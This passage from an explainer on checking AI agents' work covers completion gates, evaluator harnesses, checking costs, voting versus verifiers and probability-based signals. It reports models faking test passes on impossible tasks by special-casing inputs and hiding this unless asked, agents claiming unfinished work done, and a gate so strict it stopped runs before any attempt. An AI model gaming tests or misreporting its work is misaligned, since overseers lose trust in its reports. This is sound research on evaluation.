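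The program in the last row requires the agent to link each part of its answer to a tool result. It checks that the result exists and covers the right item and date, then repeats any calculation. This works only if someone has listed the required answers and permitted calculations in advance, which is much easier for a table lookup than for a new app. Most of the planted faults were of kinds the program was designed to catch, which gave it an advantage, but it also made no early stops on three new kinds of fault.

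The program cut early stops from 40 to 0, but completed tasks rose only from 92 to 97, which could be due to chance. Reopening a run gives the solver another attempt, which helps only if it can do the task.

A test on longer tasks had a similar result. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 carry out 108 desktop tasks with and without a completion gate. The gate starts a new session that can inspect the computer and is given the user's request, but not the solver's account of its work. It can send the solver back to work up to three times per task. In one case, it did so after finding that the solver had saved only 8 of 14 calendar events.

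The solver completed 26.9% of the tasks with the gate and 23.1% without it, a difference of four tasks. The gate sent the solver back on 28 tasks, and it went on to complete six of them. The gate passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results it checked. It was good at finding missing or unsaved files, but most of the errors it passed were wrong values or faulty reasoning. When the gate worked out an answer from the same source as the solver, it often misread the source in the same way.

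### Anthropic's three-agent harness

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that checks for unfinished features throughout a long project. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a detailed specification, and a generator builds one feature at a time. Before each feature, the generator and an evaluator agree on the criteria for counting it as done. One part of a game editor had 27 criteria. The evaluator then uses the app in a browser as a person would and scores the work. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the evaluator sends the work back with specific faults to fix.

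Anthropic asked a single agent and the full harness to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent took about 20 minutes and cost $9. Its editor looked reasonable, but the game did not work because the characters did not respond to the controls. The full harness took about six hours and cost $200. Its version had more features, and the game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

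This comparison does not show how much the evaluator contributed, because the planner also expanded the request into 16 features, the generator built them in stages, and the harness used far more computation. Each setup was run only once, and the person who designed the harness judged the results.

The evaluator also needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs, it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It tested the obvious functions and missed less common cases. The designer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions several times, but some bugs still got through.

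When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator check the app only after the generator had built it. The generator now worked coherently for more than two hours, but it still left features of a music-production program unfinished. The evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button recorded nothing. On easier tasks, Opus 4.6 did well enough alone that the evaluator was an unnecessary expense. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth using for tasks beyond what the generator can do reliably on its own.

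### When the task really cannot be done

When a task is impossible, a check that accepts only success rewards a model for faking it convincingly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied this by changing coding tests so that they contradicted the written task. For example, a task might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The instructions told the model to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that passed every test had therefore broken the instructions.

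Letting models resubmit after failed tests raised their success rate on ordinary software tasks from 80% to 83%. On impossible versions of the tasks, it raised the rate of faked passes from 33% to 38%. The work was checked by tests rather than a second model, but a second model that relies on those tests would create the same incentive to fake a pass.

*EvilGenie* (2025) points out that in many of these fakes, the model corrected a wrong test. A developer might welcome this, although the instructions in *ImpossibleBench* forbade it. Some methods are harder to defend, such as adding a special rule for the exact input a test uses.

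*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found only this kind of special rule in tests of newer models on impossible programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 faked a pass on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. All the fakes were on tasks with a single wrong test. No model passed when two tests contradicted each other, because one special rule could not satisfy both.

Repeated rejection did not seem to be the main cause of the fakes. Of 55 fakes Ghosh examined, 16 were in the first version of the code, before the model had run any test. The number of failures in a row did not help predict which runs would end in a fake. The models apparently read the tests, identified the contradiction and wrote code to fit it. But Ghosh allowed only three submissions, so the experiment does not show what happens after dozens of rejections.

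When Ghosh requested a final report, the models mentioned the special rule in all 55 cases. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 fakes. Before accepting the work, a harness can therefore ask the solver how it passed the tests and give the reply to the checker. This may not work with a model that hides its actions.

### Accepting "this cannot be done"

Letting the solver stop and ask for human help can greatly reduce faking. When Zhong and colleagues gave models this option, GPT-5's rate of faked passes on impossible software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly lowered success on ordinary tasks, and agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments sometimes used a similar option when they could have continued.

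A checker should examine a claim that a task is impossible as carefully as a claim that it is done. Claude Code's evaluator can end a run with the verdict "impossible", but it cannot retry a failed command or look for a missing file. A checker with tools could do both before accepting that the task is impossible.

Rejections also need a limit because a checker may require something that no solver can provide. Afoud and Wu saw this in a small test of VReAct, their harness with binding checks. One checker reviewed the solver's plans for answering questions and rejected all five. One objection was that a plan did not guarantee that two people were the same person, but no plan can guarantee what a search will find. After a fixed number of rejections, the harness dropped the planning step and the solver worked on the question directly, succeeding on four of the five questions.

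Claude Code has a similar limit. Its stop hooks could once keep a turn going forever, so the harness now ends the turn with a warning after the hooks block it from ending eight times in a row, unless the user sets a different number.

The rest of Afoud and Wu's test is weaker evidence for checking. They used a small Llama model on five questions that each required four linked facts. Without checks, the model answered none and kept searching until it reached a 12-step limit. When the researchers removed the limit, it continued until the company hosting the model refused further requests. With checks written in program code, it answered four questions and declined the fifth. But this version also blocked repeated searches, which alone might have stopped the endless loop.

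A gate can also be so strict that the solver gives up. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a harness that turns each request into steps with tests and reports success only if every test has run and passed. Across 1,050 runs, it falsely reported success in 0.95%, compared with 25% for StateFlow, a similar system without this rule. But it completed only about 8% of the runs correctly, while StateFlow completed 28%.

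On real software bugs, Goal-Autopilot solved nothing in 750 runs. It stopped without claiming success in 745 of them and falsely claimed success in the other five. Over the whole experiment, 93% of its stops came before the solver had done any work, because an automatic review had rejected the plan. The review rejects a plan if, for example, the request names a Python file that none of the planned tests mention. Bug reports often name files in passing, which may explain why it rejected so many plans. Deng argues that an honest stop is better than a confident wrong answer when nobody is watching. However, the harness stopped most of these runs before the solver had tried the task, so we can't tell whether it could have succeeded.

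## What does checking cost, and would the same tokens do more elsewhere?

A check can raise accuracy and still be a poor use of money, because the same tokens might do more if used for extra attempts, longer reasoning or a better solver. To compare these options, a team has to count everything a check adds to a run, including the repairs it prompts.

### The parts of the bill

Let A be the cost of the solver's first attempt, C the cost of one check, R the cost of one repair, and q the share of work that the checker sends back. With one round of checking, the average run costs

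A + C + qR

Each of A, C and R is the number of tokens the model reads times the price of reading, plus the number it writes times the price of writing. If the harness checks each repair again, for up to n rounds, and the checker sends back the same share every time, the average cost is

A + (C + qR)(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹)

Zhang and colleagues list the prices that Alibaba Cloud charged in September 2026. Qwen3.7-Max, one of their solvers, cost $1.79 per million tokens read and $5.37 per million written. Qwen3.7-Plus, their critic, cost $0.30 and $1.19. An agent resends its whole conversation to the model at every step, so most of what the model reads is repeated text. Alibaba charges a fifth of the normal reading price for this "cached" text.

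The table applies these prices to a coding task with made-up token counts:

| Step | New tokens read | Cached tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, Qwen3.7-Max | 50,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 | $0.376 |
| Check, Qwen3.7-Plus | 30,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | $0.021 |
| Same check, Qwen3.7-Max | 30,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | $0.116 |
| Repair, Qwen3.7-Max | 10,000 | 300,000 | 8,000 | $0.168 |

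Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the checker sends back 34 of every 100 results, as in the earlier example. The average run then costs $0.376 without a check, $0.454 with the cheap checker and $0.550 with the checker priced like the solver.

One repair costs eight times as much as the cheap check, because the solver rereads its own long conversation and has a higher price. Only a third of the runs get a repair, yet repairs make up almost three-quarters of the cost that the cheap check adds. Six of the 34 repairs are on work that was already right, so false alarms cost money even when the repair does no damage.

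Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. Critic calls cost the same with four critics as with four rounds of review, but the solver cost $0.48 per run with four critics and $0.63 with four rounds.

### The price of one more correct result

Dividing the added cost by the added accuracy gives the cost per additional correct result. In the example, repair raised accuracy from 60% to 69.4%, or 9.4 more correct results per 100 tasks. The cheap check and its repairs add $7.82 per 100 tasks, so each additional correct result costs $0.83. With the expensive checker, each costs $1.85. Running the solver alone costs $0.63 per correct result.

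The expensive checker might find more errors, but it would have to add about 21 correct results per 100 tasks to match the cheap one on this measure. The 95% accurate solver's accuracy fell after repair, so checking it would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

According to Zhang and colleagues' figures for Terminal-Bench, the first review cost roughly $0.90 to $1.60 per additional solved task. Further checking cost more per additional task, about $5 when going from one critic to four and about $9 when going from one round to four. Even $9 may be a bargain if a failed task takes an hour of a developer's time, but it is a lot for a task the user could just run again.

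### More attempts and a majority vote

The simplest rival to a checker is to have the solver answer several times and keep the most common answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this with a verifier at equal cost. The solver made S attempts at each problem. The same model, either trained as a verifier or just prompted to act as one, then judged each attempt V times, and the attempt with the highest average score won. If a judgment is λ times as long as an attempt, the total cost, measured in attempts, is

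S(1 + λV)

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and a checker judges each attempt 32 times. If each judgment is twice as long as an attempt, the whole process uses as many tokens as 520 attempts. A fair comparison would therefore be with a vote over 520 attempts, but many experiments compare it with a vote over 8.

This changes the result. For Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH benchmark, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many attempts. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the judgments, it needed eight times as much computation to match voting. The table shows how much more computation the verifier used than voting needed to reach its best score:

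| Model and test | To match voting | To reach the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

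Voting stopped improving at about 128 attempts for Llama-3.1-8B, so any budget left after that has to go to something else. A verifier can pick a right answer that appears only once, which a vote cannot. This helps most on hard problems, such as those from the AIME, a school maths contest. As the budget grows, it works best to increase the number of attempts faster than the number of judgments of each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best use of ten times the budget was about 3.7 times as many attempts and 2.5 times as many judgments of each.

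The crossover points are rough. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a gain of 1.7% is about two problems. Singhi and colleagues set λ from the limits on output length instead of measuring it, and they didn't count the compute used for reading. The models are old, though QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, showed the same pattern as the others.

### What the 2026 comparisons add

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested methods in which a model works further on its own answers, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It compared each method with a vote among answers, with both generating the same number of tokens. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method did reliably worse, and all ten involved a model rewriting its own answers or choosing among them.

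One test compared letting a model pick the best of its eight attempts with taking the most common answer among them. On competition mathematics, taking the most common answer scored 17.3 points higher with the 3-billion-parameter model but only 1.3 points higher with the 7-billion one, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the 7-billion model criticize and revise an answer still scored 3.6 to 6.3 points below taking the most common answer with the same compute.

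A stronger checker can do much better. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), solvers with 4 to 12 billion parameters made four attempts at each problem, and gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model, chose among the answers when they differed. Compared with a vote over the same four attempts, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 94.1% on school mathematics with 21% more tokens, from 56.4% to 66.0% on MATH-500 with 49% more, and from 24.0% to 36.7% on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam with 69% more. Half the problems were altered versions, included only if gpt-oss-120b had solved them, but the gains were similar on the originals.

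When the solvers judged their own attempts using a structured checklist, accuracy fell by two to three points. The odds rule explains why. If three of four attempts agree, the majority is usually right, so a checker needs strong evidence to overrule it. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that the checker must accept right answers more than 32 times as often as wrong ones. With the same checklist on school mathematics, this ratio was 1.6 for the solvers and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b.

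However, this experiment did not compare the checker with a vote that used the same amount of compute. Adding a fourth attempt had raised the vote's score by only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so four more would probably not have matched the checker. Agrawal and colleagues also did not test gpt-oss-120b alone on the original problems. If it did better that way, there would be little reason to use the small solvers.

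### Longer reasoning or a better solver

Some checks help only because the first attempt was too short. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, gave Qwen3-4B up to 4,096 tokens per problem, then had it test its own answers and repair those that failed. In another run, they doubled the first limit and skipped the check. On MATH-500, counting tokens read as well as written, the results were:

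| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Extra tokens per additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short limit, no check | 59.0% | 4,313 | – |
| Short limit, check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 23,100 |
| Short limit, check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 16,100 |
| Long limit, no check | 76.0% | 5,124 | 4,800 |

The longer limit matched the best check with 28% fewer tokens, because many of the first attempts had hit the short limit before finishing. On school mathematics, the longer limit used slightly fewer tokens than the short one, because the harness less often had to make an extra call to get a final answer. Dip and colleagues therefore advise choosing a good limit for the first attempt before adding a check.

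In the worked example, the original solver with the cheap check reaches 69.4% accuracy at $0.454 per task. Another solver is the better buy if it reaches that accuracy alone for less, so it could cost up to 21% more per task than the original solver.

Sometimes a cheaper solver is the better buy. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, show that if attempts are independent and a perfect test recognizes success, a large budget should go to the solver with the highest value of

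−ln(1 − p) / c

where p is its success rate and c its cost per attempt. The 60% solver at $0.376 scores 2.4. A 30% solver at $0.10 scores 3.6, and four attempts by it would succeed 76% of the time for $0.40.

Dong and Shigida tested this on 216 programming contest problems, with a limit of $2 per problem. Repeated single calls solved more problems than an agent that could run and debug its code, both for the same money and the same number of calls. But the contest's judge identified correct programs, and most work has no such judge. With the imperfect checker from the running example, the 30% solver's accepted answers would be right only 56% of the time, however many attempts it made. Contest problems also don't require exploring an existing codebase, which is much of what coding agents do.

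### What counts as an equal budget

Singhi et al. and Mirzaei compare methods at equal numbers of tokens written. Dip et al. report the total tokens models read and write, while Dong and Shigida compare methods at equal dollar cost and, separately, at equal numbers of calls. Matching calls can mislead because it counts a one-word verdict the same as a long proof.

Counting only the tokens a model writes usually makes checking look more efficient than it is, because the checker also has to read the solver's work. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), checking an answer to a graduate-level science question step by step used as many tokens as 8 extra attempts when counting only written tokens, and as many as 19 when counting all tokens. The checker declined to answer many of the questions. When voting was used to answer the same share of questions, the results did not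 establish whether checking was better, worse or equally good.

Mirzaei found the same bias. Having a model choose among eight attempts required reading up to 1.42 tokens for each token written, compared with at most 0.37 for voting. Counting the tokens read widened the smallest model's deficit on school mathematics from 7.7 to 9.1 points. Even a full token count gives a small model's tokens the same weight as a large model's, so dollar cost is a better comparison for a team choosing between products.

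### Checking less often

The most direct way to save tokens is to check only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Wan, Wu and colleagues (*Derailer-Rerailer*, 2024) proposed sampling a few answers to a question and running a check that uses many tokens only if the answers disagreed. They measured efficiency as accuracy gained per 1,000 tokens, the inverse of tokens per additional correct answer, and found their method two to three times as efficient as existing checks.

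Agrawal and colleagues used the same rule. It skipped the check on 74% of the school mathematics problems, and without it their structured check would have increased token use by 168% instead of 44%. The rule saved few tokens on the entrance exam, where the four attempts agreed only 10% of the time. When they did agree, the shared answer was wrong in 46% of cases, and those errors went unchecked.

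The first attempt can also show whether a check is worthwhile. Dip and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on signals such as the length of the answer and whether it had hit the token limit. Using this model to choose which answers to check gave 75.9% accuracy on MATH-500, close to the 76.3% they got with a trained language model. On school mathematics, it selected 2.8% of the answers. Checking selectively also avoids errors that checking can introduce. On everyday knowledge questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, while a vote over five attempts raised it to 78.4% for about five times the tokens.

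### Making each check cheaper

Training a verifier can cut the number of judgments it needs. Singhi and colleagues' trained verifier matched an untrained one with up to 16 times less computation. OpenHands reduces the computation for each judgment by using a small trained verifier.

A checker can also save tokens by writing only a short verdict. In *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a coding problem and the proposed changes, then writes a single token, "pass" or "fail". The harness uses this verdict and other quick checks to decide whether to run full testing. One setup assigns a cost of 90 to full testing, 10 to writing a solution, 5 to Haiku's verdict, 2 to running the public tests and 1 to checking the syntax. The harness can therefore run all three smaller checks first for less than a tenth of the cost of a full test. However, a short verdict reduces only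 what the checker writes, not what it has to read, and it gives the solver nothing specific to fix.

Using the same number of tokens differently can help more than using fewer. At about 128,000 tokens per proof, judging each proof repeatedly caught 41% of wrong proofs in an undergraduate contest. Nie and colleagues' method, which proposes specific errors and then confirms them, caught 86%. Both methods were allowed to reject at most 5% of correct proofs.

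### Reading the checker's token probabilities

A checker can give a useful signal without writing anything, because a language model calculates how likely each token was to come next as it reads a text. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have a second model read the question and the solver's answer once, then measure how improbable the answer is under that model. In their example, Llama-3-8B states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives the token "1942" a low probability, which flags a likely error even though Llama's confidence was high.

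Their main score, cross-model perplexity, is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability that the checker gives to token t. If every token has a probability of one half, the score is 2, and if every token has a probability of 1%, it is 100. A second score, cross-model entropy, measures how uncertain the checker is about what should come next, whichever token the solver wrote.

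The table shows how often each method ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | General knowledge (multiple choice) | Trivia with a source passage | Trivia from memory | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
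| Checker writes its own answer and compares | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

On multiple-choice questions, reading the probabilities worked almost as well as having the checker write its own answer. A more accurate checker had no clear advantage there, and models of similar size from different families worked well together. On trivia, a more accurate checker helped because it was more likely to know the missing fact.

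The signal is weak for mathematics, where an answer can contain many steps and an error may affect only a few tokens. It also fails when the checker and solver lack the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B checked trivia answers from Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, perplexity scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Unusual wording can also raise the perplexity of a correct answer.

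Gorbett and Jana tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they never used a checker less accurate than the solver. They suggest using the scores to decide which answers to send to a person or a full check. On school mathematics, a filter this weak would miss many errors or flag many right answers, and each right answer it flagged would lead to an unnecessary check.
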